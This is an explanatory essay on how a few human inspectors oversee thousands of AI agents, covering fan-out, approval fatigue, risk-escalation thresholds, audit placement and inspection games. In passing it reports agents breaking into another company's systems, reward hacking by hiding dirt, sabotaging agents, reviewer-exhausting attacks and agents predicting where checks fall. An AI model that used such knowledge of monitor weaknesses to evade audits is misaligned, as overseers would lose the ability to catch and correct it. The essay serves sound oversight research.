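# Oversight of many autonomous AI agents by a few human inspectors

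## What changes when AI agents outnumber the people who inspect them?

Overseeing AI agents means checking what AI systems do when they act on their own, and correcting or stopping them when they perform badly. This was hardly a separate job when one person worked with one system and read each answer before using it. It became one when organisations began running thousands of agents at once, day and night, without a matching increase in staff. The people in charge cannot read most of what the agents produce, so they have to choose what to read and find other ways to oversee the rest.

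### The basic terms, and a company to try them on

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, without a person approving each step. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines agents similarly and describes human oversight of them as "limited or intermittent".

Plenty of ordinary software also runs without step-by-step approval. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) distinguishes agents from such software by when their behaviour is determined. An automated trading program follows a strategy that analysts wrote before it started, so an engineer can read and test that strategy beforehand. An agent receives a goal, often in everyday language, and works out a course of action as it goes. Tests before release can examine the system that makes the plans, but the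 plans don't exist yet, so much of the checking has to happen later. Foster adds that by the time anyone notices a problem, the agent may have made the decisions behind it long before, perhaps with nobody watching.

An inspector is a person who examines what agents do and can correct, stop or sanction them. Organisations do not always make clear who has the power to stop an agent. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes how researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI analysed the public disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They found no named person or team with the power to pause, restrict or reroute a model. Someone inside each company may well hold that power, but outsiders cannot tell who.

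A company might have five inspectors for 1,000 coding agents, which write and test software and submit changes to the company's shared code. Its oversight ratio, the number of agents per inspector, would be 200.

If five inspectors each work 40 hours a week, they have 200 hours between them, or 12 minutes a week for each of 1,000 agents. An agent that runs all 168 hours of the week therefore gets about one minute of inspection for every 840 minutes of work. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent submits 50 changes a week. The inspectors would then have 50,000 changes to review, with about 14 seconds for each. If a careful review takes half an hour, they can review 400 changes, or 0.8 per cent. To review them all, the company would need 625 inspectors.

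Inspectors' working hours also limit oversight. If all five keep office hours, an agent that goes wrong at six on Friday evening carries on until nine on Monday morning, 63 hours later. The company can stagger the shifts, since the inspectors' combined 200 hours a week are just enough to keep one person on duty at all times, but for most of the week that person oversees all 1,000 agents alone.

### How many agents run today

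Some real deployments are much larger than this. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposing to report regularly on how well it oversees its own agents, among other things. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, puts the number at over 30,000.

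According to Mint, an automated monitor checks every action these agents take before it takes effect, usually within seconds. In August, the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000 in total. Another automated system later reads transcripts of what the agents did. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person.

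People review 50 flagged transcripts a week, or one in every 2,000. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the system flags only one or two transcripts per 1,000. If both figures describe the same pool, the agents produce between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, and a person looks at one in every million or two. If each case took an hour, reviewing all 50 would take one person a little more than a working week.

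These are Anthropic's own numbers about its own systems, though the company plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such metrics. They are also hard to read as evidence of safety. If a monitor blocks one decision in 47,000, we can't tell from that rate alone whether the agents rarely do anything wrong or the monitor misses things. The numbers do show the scale of the work. A billion decisions spread over 30,000 agents is roughly one decision per agent every 80 seconds. At that pace, the invented company's 1,000 agents would make about 7.5 million decisions a week, and its five inspectors, dividing them up, would have a tenth of a second for each.

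The amount of human review seems to grow slowly. Help Net Security reported that in June 2026 people at Anthropic reviewed about thirty summaries a week, and that the company monitored its coding agents only after a session had ended. Two months later, an automated monitor checked every action before it ran, and people reviewed about fifty cases, which may not be the same kind of item as the summaries.

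OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures agent use in dollars at list prices. In October 2026, the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of agent work a day, up 62 per cent from September. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000 a day, more than double September's. Dollar values don't show how many agents were running, and a single month may be unusual, but no company can hire inspectors fast enough to match that growth.

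The agents' work also fails too often to be accepted without inspection. OpenAI estimates that agents succeed on their own in 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and in 35 per cent of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. An inspector at such a company is therefore looking for rare dangerous acts among many ordinary failures, and an agent's success at one kind of task doesn't reliably predict its success at another.

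Human code review has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, according to a report by the technology news site The Decoder on *When AI builds itself*, the company's account of AI's part in its own research. The reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. When one part of a job gets faster, the part that stays slow limits the whole. If review takes up a fifth of the time needed to bring a change into use, changes can arrive at most five times faster, even if agents cut all the other work to nothing. Any further gain has to come from spending less time on review, which gives a company in a hurry a reason to shorten it.

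Individual tasks are getting longer too. Anthropic cites a finding by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could do at least 16 hours' worth of human work. To check one such task in full, an inspector may have to follow the equivalent of two working days of decisions.

Figures of this kind are still scarce. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note that existing data are mainly capability benchmarks, which may not show whether people's ability to oversee AI research keeps pace as that research accelerates. They propose metrics to fill this gap.

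### Too much work, or work that is too hard

A company can run short of human judgement in two ways. People may be able to judge any single piece of work well but have too much of it to check, or the work may be too difficult for them to judge, however long they look.

Inspectors can miss obvious mistakes when they have too many agents to check. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic put Claude in charge of an office vending machine. The agent sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and ended the month with a loss. In a later version at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Anyone who checked the sales could see that a shop should not sell below cost, but if five people oversaw 1,000 shops, nobody would be checking any given shop most of the time.

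A shortage of skill would arise if one of the 1,000 coding agents rewrote the company's encryption and the new version passed every test but contained a weakness that only a few specialists would recognise. The five inspectors could spend a month reviewing it and still approve it. More inspectors with the same skills would not help, although they would have saved the shop.

In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025) starts from the economic theory of principals and agents, which studies what happens when one party delegates work to another who knows more about it. The usual remedies are to design incentives, monitor the work and enforce the terms. Kolt doubts that these will work for AI agents that "make uninterpretable decisions and operate at unprecedented speed and scale". Such agents pose both problems, because inspectors lack the skill to interpret their decisions and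 the hours to keep up with them.

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for work on both shortages. The term goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, which uses the example of a cleaning robot. Ideally, one would train the robot on how happy its user would be after examining the office in detail for a few hours. Nobody has a few hours for every training example, so the robot learns from something quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and may learn to hide the dirt. The user can judge whether an office is clean, so the original difficulty was a shortage of time.

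Later discussion often turned to the harder case of a very powerful AI system whose actions have subtle properties that people cannot understand at all. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that this misses the more central use of the techniques, which is overseeing many actions that people could usually understand individually if they spent long enough on them. Because there are so many actions, it argues, a project has to set a budget of human labour for each one. That budget determines which problems people catch, and it is far smaller than the budget of the whole project. The invented company's inspectors could all spend a week on one suspicious change, 200 hours in total, but an equal split gives each change 14 seconds. With that split, they will usually miss flaws that take between 14 seconds and 200 hours to find, even though they are able to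 catch any one of them.

The essay concedes that even the whole budget would be too little to check a sufficiently subtle action. In that case, there is no practical difference between lacking the resources to check an action and being unable to check it at all. How often this happens depends on how far the agents surpass the people. The essay assumes that much of the danger comes from early systems that are not much smarter than humans. OpenAI's October figures fit that assumption fairly well, since agents that fail at more than half of their half-day tasks must be producing many errors that a competent colleague could find. But we can infer little from these figures about the agents of a few years from now.

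Delay is a separate problem from the number of checks that people can do, because a correct verdict may still come too late. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's automated review of its coding agents covered about 99.9 per cent of their traffic but arrived some 30 minutes afterwards. At one decision every 80 seconds, the average pace at Anthropic, an agent makes about 22 more decisions in that time. The company could make each agent wait for the verdict, but then 1,000 agents would be waiting for five people, which would defeat most of the purpose of having them.

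Reviewers who are short of time can also lose skill. When an agent hands over its code, it attaches its own account of what it did and why, and according to the Oxford and SaferAI researchers' analysis, reviewers tend to go along with that account. A reviewer with 14 seconds will presumably rely on it even more. Over the months, reviewers also come to judge what is normal by the code and tests that agents write. If the agents share a blind spot, their tests will have it too, and the inspectors will have lost part of the standard they once used to spot problems.

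### Four ways to respond

The company can use its 200 inspector hours on the few hundred cases that most need human review and leave the rest unreviewed. Agents will escalate some of the cases for review, either because they are unsure or because a rule requires it. Foster describes this approach as a shift from giving commands to allocating attention. It is plainly better than giving every case 14 seconds, provided that the company can identify the important cases, and it can't rely on escalation alone for that because an agent that is wrong but confident does not escalate.

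Random inspection avoids that weakness. The five inspectors pick 400 changes at random and check them in full, so an agent cannot escape inspection by making its work look unremarkable. Tax offices also use random audits, but they rely on fines to deter taxpayers, and it is less obvious what a coding agent would lose if it were caught.

Anthropic's 50 cases a week come from a system that relies heavily on AI overseers, which are AI systems that check other agents and report to inspectors. An overseer can read all 50,000 changes and work without breaks. However, it may miss the same problems as the agents it checks, especially if both run on the same model. It can also become outdated. Help Net Security notes that when a company brings in a new model, the monitor keeps grading it against the old one until someone updates the rules.

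Or the company can change the conditions under which the agents work, so that less goes wrong. Its governing configuration is the full set of settings for the 1,000 agents: what they may do without approval, how much computing time they may use, how often they are audited, what happens after a failed audit, and which agents may message each other. Managers could choose these settings by hand, but ten settings with five possible values each make nearly ten million combinations, and a rule that looks sensible alone may cause problems when combined with another.

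Another response is therefore to use a search, an automated procedure that proposes configurations, tests them (in a simulated copy of the company, say) and keeps the best. People give it a measure of success, called the objective, such as the number of changes still in use without a fault after 30 days. They also set constraints, which a configuration must respect however well it scores on the objective. For example, no agent may ever touch customer data, or the whole arrangement must use no more than 200 inspector hours a week. A search can combine the other three responses because it can adjust the share of work to audit at random, the threshold for escalation and the use of AI overseers.

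Agents may still find a way around a rule that did well in the tests, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The search also gives the five inspectors a page of rules to read instead of 50,000 changes. That is much less reading, but they now have to judge what those rules will lead 1,000 agents to do.

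## How many agents can one person supervise, and which cases should reach that person?

Long before companies had coding agents, robotics researchers were estimating how many robots one person could run. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich call this number "fan-out". It depends on how long a robot can work acceptably unattended and how long a person then needs to get it back on course.

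### The fan-out estimate

Suppose that an agent can work alone for 27 minutes before its results become unacceptable, and that a person then needs 3 minutes to check what it has done and give it new instructions. The 27 minutes are its neglect time and the 3 minutes its interaction time. Each agent takes up 3 minutes in every 30, or a tenth of the person's time, so one person can keep ten agents going:

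fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 27 / 3 + 1 = 10

The company with five inspectors and 1,000 coding agents needs a fan-out of 200 agents per inspector. If each interaction takes 3 minutes, every agent has to work acceptably for 597 minutes, or almost ten hours, between interactions. If the agents can work acceptably for only 27 minutes, the inspector has about eight seconds for each interaction.

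Building agents that can work alone for longer may not let one person supervise more of them, because Olsen and Goodrich warn that it can also increase the effort of dealing with each one. They imagine a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might run for a long time without help, but writing the instructions would take so long that the person would gain nothing. Coding agents have a similar problem, because an agent that runs for longer usually leaves more work to review. If the neglect time doubles to 54 minutes and the review time doubles to 6 minutes, the fan-out is still ten.

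Interaction time is also hard to measure, because most of the effort is thinking, and an observer can't easily tell whether someone is thinking about a robot or something else. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore measure the fan-out and how long a robot stays active, and calculate the interaction effort from those. If a person can keep only four agents going and each runs for 27 minutes, every interaction takes 9 minutes of the person's time, even if they spend only 3 of them typing.

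Part of the hidden effort comes from supervising many robots at once. Olsen and Goodrich note that each robot takes more effort to supervise as the number of robots grows, because the person has to remember what each one was doing. The formula therefore overestimates how many agents one person can supervise if someone measures the interaction time with a single agent and applies it to ten.

### What waiting does to the number

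A person with ten agents on this schedule has no spare time, so if one agent needs 10 minutes of help instead of 3, the others fall 7 minutes behind and the person can't catch up.

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) argues that estimates of how many drones one person can control have to include the time that drones spend waiting for that person, because a long wait can lead to a failure. Course slides of the same title by Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009) give three reasons why a drone waits: the operator is working out and solving its problem, is helping other drones first, or has lost track of events and is slow to respond to a new situation.

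A simple way to include the delays is to add them to the interaction time. Suppose that each agent spends 2 minutes in the queue and another 4 before the person notices the problem and picks up the thread. The estimate falls from ten agents to four:

27 / (3 + 2 + 4) + 1 = 4

This is rough, because a person can help one agent while another queues, so a minute of queueing doesn't use up a minute of attention. But the queued agent is idle for that minute or, worse, still making mistakes.

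In their simulation, Cummings and Mitchell found that including wait times cut the predicted number of drones one operator could control by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. Even in a highly automated system where the operator dealt only with exceptions, this kind of delay cut the number by 36 per cent. Applied to the ten agents above, those reductions would leave about three agents and six agents respectively. The 36 per cent cut is more worrying for software companies, because most of them hope their inspectors will handle only exceptions.

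### Where software agents differ from robots

In their work on robot teams, Crandall and Cummings (2007) explicitly assume that the robots are all alike and perform independent tasks. Coding agents in one company often don't have independent tasks, because they work on the same code. If one agent introduces a fault, others may build on it while the inspector is busy elsewhere, and the inspector must then correct several agents.

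It can also be easier to see when a robot needs help than when a coding agent does. The simple robot in Olsen and Goodrich's example drives in a given direction until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. A coding agent that has misunderstood its task may carry on for hours. Olsen and Goodrich note that a robot can also close in on its target quickly while driving into a dead end, but someone looking at a map can see the dead end. An inspector has no comparable view of a code change that passes every test but does the wrong thing.

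The most serious difference is that an agent can cause harm suddenly. Neglect time describes a gradual decline in performance that a person can then reverse. A single command can delete a customer database in a second, so it makes little sense to ask how many minutes an agent with that power can safely go unattended. Fan-out is useful for estimating how many agents a person can keep productive, but it doesn't measure how many that person can keep safe. For safety, many coding tools make the agent ask for permission before it acts.

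### How developers oversee agents in practice

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee agents. Twelve of the developers used agents every day, and twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers described four forms of oversight. Some set limits before giving an agent any task, such as a list of things it must never delete, while others kept the default settings. Many planned the work with the agent and split it into small pieces. They could also watch the agent while it worked, but they rarely did, and most never looked at its reasoning unless prompted. They talked mostly about the fourth form, reviewing the finished work.

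The researchers suspect that small tasks explain the lack of live monitoring, since an agent that finishes quickly leaves little to watch. One developer found that an agent rarely got back on track after being corrected midway, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

Reviewing the agent's code took a lot of effort. When developers found a fault and told the agent to fix it, they felt they had to read everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts too. They also knew the code less well than if they had written it. One developer who only wanted to change a font size spent quite a while working out how the code fitted together.

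The developers took shortcuts to save time. Several read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Many relied on tests and treated code that passed as correct. They skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent when the subject was unfamiliar. One developer, who had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

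Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and they are probably right in many cases. Reading test results is a sensible way to find ordinary bugs. But the shortcuts are least effective for the faults that most need a human, such as code that passes the tests for the wrong reason or an agent that departs from its plan. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects also means checking its work least in the areas the supervisor knows least about.

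The forms of oversight also scale differently. A list of forbidden actions takes about as long to write for 1,000 agents as for one, but planning and review take time for every task. Limits set in advance are therefore much more attractive when one person supervises many agents, although several developers felt they had little real control over what an agent did once it started.

The interviews covered only seventeen people, most of them at one company, so they don't show how common any of this is. The interviewees also gave their agents fairly small tasks, and the interviews took place before the longer-running agents of 2026. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer named Kai, who usually runs three or four agent sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. He goes back to reviewing each action when the work affects other teams. One customer in a vendor's article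 is weak evidence, but his three or four sessions are far fewer than 200.

### What happens when people approve every action

For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

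If 97 per cent of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97 per cent of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. To find out what users would do with a harmful request, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

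Testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. The rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed. Using both would have stopped 943, so human approval would have added very little to the check.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had a reason to want human approval to look bad. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. Part of the decline over a session may also be due to people who click through quickly, because they see more requests and so make up more of the later responses. Still, 13.6 per cent is so low that these problems would need to have skewed the results a great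 deal for per-action approval to be a reliable safeguard.

People also turn the requests off. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users had switched off permission checks at some point or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent act without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that this share rises as they gain experience.

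Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, against 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some of that gap must come from preference, since a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wanted. But the gap is also consistent with people paying more attention when they get fewer, more important questions.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this "approval fatigue" with older research on automation. One finding is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Another is the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does by itself, the less its operators practise and follow what is happening, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. An inspector who handles only the rare difficult cases likewise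 gets less practice and is less prepared for them.

Their paper argues a position rather than reporting a new experiment. It draws on the interviews with the 17 developers, and Passi worked on both papers, so it doesn't independently confirm the interview findings. Its practical suggestions include rotating reviewers and training them to recognise signs of fatigue. These would help a tired inspector, but they don't reduce the number of cases.

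### Escalation as a limited budget

To reduce the number of actions an inspector reviews, a company has to decide which ones need review. A common approach is to have an automated system score the risk of each proposed action, say from 0 for harmless to 100 for extremely dangerous. Actions that score below a set threshold go ahead, and the rest wait for a person. Lowering the threshold sends more actions to the inspector.

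If inspectors never got tired, lowering the threshold could only help them catch more danger. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption. In his model, a reviewer catches every dangerous action at first. After a certain number of reviews, called the reviewer's capacity, reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches a floor of 20 per cent:

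reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (reviews beyond capacity)

In a hypothetical example, one inspector can review 50 cases a day. The agents propose 1,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous, and the dangerous ones are spread evenly among the cases that reach the inspector.

| Threshold | Cases escalated | Dangerous cases among them | Dangerous cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 | 14 | 14 |
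| 50 | 200 | 18 | about 9 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 20 | about 5 |

At a threshold of 80, six dangerous actions go ahead without review, but the inspector is fresh for all 50 cases and catches the other 14. Lowering the threshold to 50 sends her four more dangerous actions and 146 more harmless ones. Her reliability starts to fall after the 50th review and reaches 20 per cent at the 90th, so it averages about 48 per cent over the day. She catches about nine of the 18 dangerous actions she now sees. If every action goes to her, she catches about five of all 20.

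Turan tested the idea on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many of them chosen to be hard. He labelled 83 as needing either approval or an outright block. A language model scored most of the unclear actions. The penalty was 1 for an unnecessary escalation and 50 for letting through an action that should have been blocked. With a reviewer who never tired, escalating almost everything gave the lowest penalty, because the scoring system was too weak to be trusted with these cases.

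With a reviewer who tires, safety rose and then fell as the share of escalated actions grew. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the best policy escalated 64 per cent of actions and let through 42 per cent of the dangerous ones, while escalating everything let through 57 per cent. For a reviewer with a capacity of 50, the best policy escalated 72 per cent of actions and let through 22 per cent of the dangerous ones, compared with 39 per cent under full escalation.

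These figures come from a simulation with no human reviewers, and Turan says the inverted U follows from his assumption about fatigue. The decline among Anthropic's testers makes a similar assumption plausible, but they started at about 17 per cent, while a fresh reviewer in the model has a perfect score. If the inspector in the invented example caught 17 per cent of dangerous cases in her first 50 reviews and 5 per cent afterwards, she would catch two or three of the 20 dangerous actions at the high threshold and about one at either lower threshold. The high threshold would still be best, but none of the three would make the company safe. Improving fresh reviewers' judgement might then matter more than reducing their fatigue.

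The result also depends on the order of the cases. If the inspector could collect the day's 200 cases and start with the highest scores, she would catch the 14 most suspicious actions while she was still fresh, and perhaps one of the remaining four later. The lower threshold would then do slightly better than the higher one. She usually can't do this with approval requests, because each agent is waiting for an answer. A company can sort its cases by risk when it reviews finished work, or when the agents can wait.

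An attacker can also exploit the reviewer's fatigue. Turan simulates someone who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones. Under a cautious policy that escalates 88 per cent of routine actions, 50 harmless actions send 44 cases to the reviewer, well past the reviewer's capacity of 25, and the malicious action gets through 40 per cent of the time. A policy that escalates 26 per cent of routine actions keeps the reviewer from tiring until the attacker has sent about 100 harmless actions, but then it fails too.

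No threshold can be correct for everyone, because people disagree about what counts as risky. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions as three different reviewers would. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 safe, and the "cautious" one called 45 safe. Real reviewers may differ more or less than these invented ones, but the company still has to decide how much risk it will accept and can't leave that to the scoring system.

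At this scale, even a low error rate produces many false alarms. Anthropic found that its automated check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in its employees' real work. At that rate, the company with 1,000 agents would get about 30,000 false alarms a week from its roughly 7.5 million decisions. If every false alarm went to an inspector, the 200 inspector hours would allow 24 seconds for each.

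Claude Code therefore doesn't ask a person each time. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no check, since reading changes nothing and edits are easy to review later. Other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to the automated check. When it blocks one, the agent usually finds a safer way, though it may also ask the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool goes back to asking a person for approval. This spares people most of the false alarms, and a series of blocked attempts is a better sign that something is wrong than a single one. However, if an agent takes a single dangerous action and the check misses it, no person is alerted.

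### Placing checks in a network of agents

A risk threshold applies to each action separately, but when agents use one another's work, the value of a check also depends on where in the chain it comes. A mistake in a figure that 20 other agents rely on does more damage than the same mistake in a final footnote, and catching it early saves the others from redoing their work.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, propose a way to place a limited number of checks in such a network. Their system draws a map of the agents' outputs, with an arrow from each output to every output that depends on it. It then gives each output a weight:

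weight = rounds since the last check of the agent that produced it × (1 + number of later outputs that depend on it)

A high weight means that nobody has checked the agent for a while, or that many others rely on its work, or both. For every output, the system adds up the weights of all the unchecked work that feeds into it, including its own. The sum of these totals over the whole network is the "cumulative exposure", and the goal is to minimize it with the checks available. A check covers all the work since the previous check on each path, so later agents can treat work that passes as sound.

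In a chain of four outputs, A feeds B, B feeds C, and C feeds D. If every agent was last checked one round ago, the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1. With no checks, the unchecked work adds up to 4 at A, 7 at B, 9 at C and 10 at D, for a total exposure of 30. The company can make one check.

| Where the check goes | Exposure left |
|---|---|
| A | 18 |
| B | 16 |
| C | 21 |
| D | 30 |

The best place to check is B, because a check there covers both A's and B's work and comes early enough to protect C and D. Checking only the final output leaves the exposure at 30, because by then every earlier step has used unchecked work. But if A's agent had gone two rounds without a check, A's weight would double to 8, and A would become the best place to check.

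A large network has too many possible combinations of checks to try them all. Wang and colleagues therefore use a greedy algorithm, which places the check that removes the most exposure, recalculates the rest and repeats until the budget runs out. This is quick but may miss a better combination. The algorithm always checks the final answer in the last round. If a check finds a problem, the system blocks the affected work, goes back to the last sound point and runs that part again.

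The researchers tested this on networks in which a fifth of the agents deliberately introduced errors. On a set of coordination tasks for 4 to 16 agents, the average score fell from 0.816 to 0.441 under attack and recovered to 0.821 with the checks. A method in which agents inspect one another in every round scored slightly higher, 0.836, but used about a fifth more computation than BRA-Audit. BRA-Audit itself used about twice as many tokens (the chunks of text that language models read and write) as runs with neither attacks nor checks.

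More checking didn't always help. On a task in which agents developed research ideas, checking 60 per cent of the eligible outputs gave a score of 0.906, and checking all of them gave 0.897. More checking also raised more false alarms. When no agent was misbehaving, 6 per cent of runs of the research task had a false alarm with 40 per cent of the outputs checked, and 16 per cent did with all of them checked. The checkers were language models, which don't tire as people do, so this reason to limit checks is separate from the one in Turan's model.

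The results are also hard to apply to human inspectors because the checkers were language models. The recommended setting checks 40 per cent of outputs, while the five inspectors can review 0.8 per cent of their agents' changes. Even at 20 per cent, the score on a set of reasoning questions fell from 0.86 to 0.76. With fewer checks, each one also has to cover more work. A person who checks one output in 125 may face a long trail of earlier decisions, and the half hour the company allows for a careful review may not be enough.

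The company can still use the weights to decide what its inspectors check first. Removing the time since the last check from the formula lowered the average coordination score from 0.821 to 0.758, and removing the number of dependent outputs lowered it to 0.793. Both seem worth tracking, and neither requires guessing which agent will misbehave.

Having checks at all mattered more than placing them carefully. On the reasoning questions, the score under attack was 0.393. Checking 40 per cent of outputs at random raised it to 0.820, and placing the same number of checks with the algorithm raised it to 0.860. Random placement therefore gave about 91 per cent of the algorithm's improvement on these questions, and about 85 per cent on the research task. An agent that knows the algorithm could also work out where the next check will fall, which it can't do when checks are random. These experiments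 didn't test that advantage.

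## What can a few inspections achieve across many agents?

Random audits can find faults that agents have already caused, and the risk of an audit may also deter agents from causing new ones. These two goals require very different numbers of audits, so a company has to know which one its audits are meant to achieve.

### What a random sample finds

Suppose that 1 per cent of the changes submitted by the company's 1,000 coding agents contain a certain fault, and that an inspector who checks a faulty change always notices. One random check misses the fault with probability 0.99, two checks both miss it with probability 0.99 × 0.99, and so on. If f is the share of faulty work and n the number of checks, then

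chance of finding at least one fault = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fault affects 1 per cent of changes, inspectors who check 298 changes at random have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, because 0.99^298 is about 0.05. If the fault affects only 0.1 per cent of changes, they need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. Dividing 3 by the share of faulty changes gives a quick estimate of the number of checks needed.

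The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total amount of work. About 298 are enough whether the agents submit 50,000 changes or 50 million, which makes random sampling attractive when the number of agents grows faster than the number of inspectors. The five inspectors can review 400 changes a week, which gives them a 98 per cent chance of seeing a fault that affects 1 per cent of the work and a 33 per cent chance of seeing one that affects 0.1 per cent.

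Finding one example of a fault doesn't remove the others. If a fault affects 1% of 50,000 changes, 500 changes are faulty, and 400 checks will find about four of them. Inspectors have to find the rest another way, for example by searching the code for the same pattern. Inspectors also miss faults. If they notice only half of the faulty changes they check, they need about 600 checks instead of 298 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

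Sampling is best at finding faults that many agents share, and agents that run on the same model may well share its faults. It is poor at finding a single bad agent. If one agent among 10,000 is sabotaging its work and the inspectors examine 298 at random, they have a 3 per cent chance of examining the saboteur. They would have to examine 9,500 to have a 95 per cent chance.

The inspectors could sample changes instead of agents. If each of the 10,000 agents submits 50 changes a week, the saboteur submits 50 of the 500,000, and 400 checks have about a 4 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Over a year, the chance rises to about 88 per cent, but by then the saboteur has submitted 2,600 bad changes. If it submits only one bad change, the chance that the week's checks include it is less than one in a thousand.

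### How the risk of an audit can deter

An audit can also affect work that nobody checks, if the agent considers the risk of an audit when deciding what to do. Economists and mathematicians study this with "inspection games", in which one side can gain by breaking the rules and the other can inspect only some of the time. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) traces these games to 1960s research on arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. Later work applied them to tax, pollution and the auditing of accounts.

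Suppose that each of the 1,000 agents has one important change to submit this week and could skip a required security test. Skipping it gains the agent g = 1, in whatever units count for the agent. If an audit catches the agent, it loses that gain and pays a penalty of L = 9. With an audit probability of p, the agent can expect

(1 − p) × g − p × L

from skipping the test, and nothing extra from running it. The gain disappears when the two are equal:

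p = g / (g + L) = 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1

The company therefore has to audit 100 of the 1,000 changes, or just over 100 to make running the test strictly better. At half an hour each, that takes 50 of the inspectors' 200 hours. If they have time for only 20 audits, p is 0.02 and the penalty has to rise to 49 times the gain. If the agents could cheat on any of their 50,000 weekly changes, the inspectors' 400 reviews would make p 0.008, and the penalty would have to be 124 times the gain.

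The audit rate also has to rise when auditors miss violations. If an audit catches a violation with probability d, the formula becomes

p = g / (d × (g + L))

With L = 9 and auditors who catch half of the violations, the company needs 200 audits. Anthropic's paid testers stopped only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. If the company's auditors did no better, the company would need about 735 audits, although the testers were approving commands one by one rather than doing full audits. If the auditors caught fewer than one violation in ten, the agents would gain by skipping the test even if the company audited every change. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because an agent has less reason to comply if it may be penalised anyway.

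So far, the inspector has followed a fixed audit rate. In an inspection game, the inspector also chooses how often to audit, and auditing takes time. Suppose an audit takes half an hour, an uncaught violation takes 10 hours to repair, and an audit always catches a violation in time to prevent the damage.

| | Inspector audits | Inspector does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent skips the test | agent −9, inspector −0.5 | agent +1, inspector −10 |
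| Agent runs the test | agent 0, inspector −0.5 | agent 0, inspector 0 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the agent always runs the test, the inspector does better by not auditing. If the inspector never audits, the agent does better by skipping the test, which gives the inspector a reason to audit again. In the only equilibrium, which is mixed, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing. The inspector audits 10 per cent of the time, as above. The agent skips the test 5 per cent of the time, because at that rate the expected damage without an audit (5 per cent of 10 hours) equals the half hour an audit takes.

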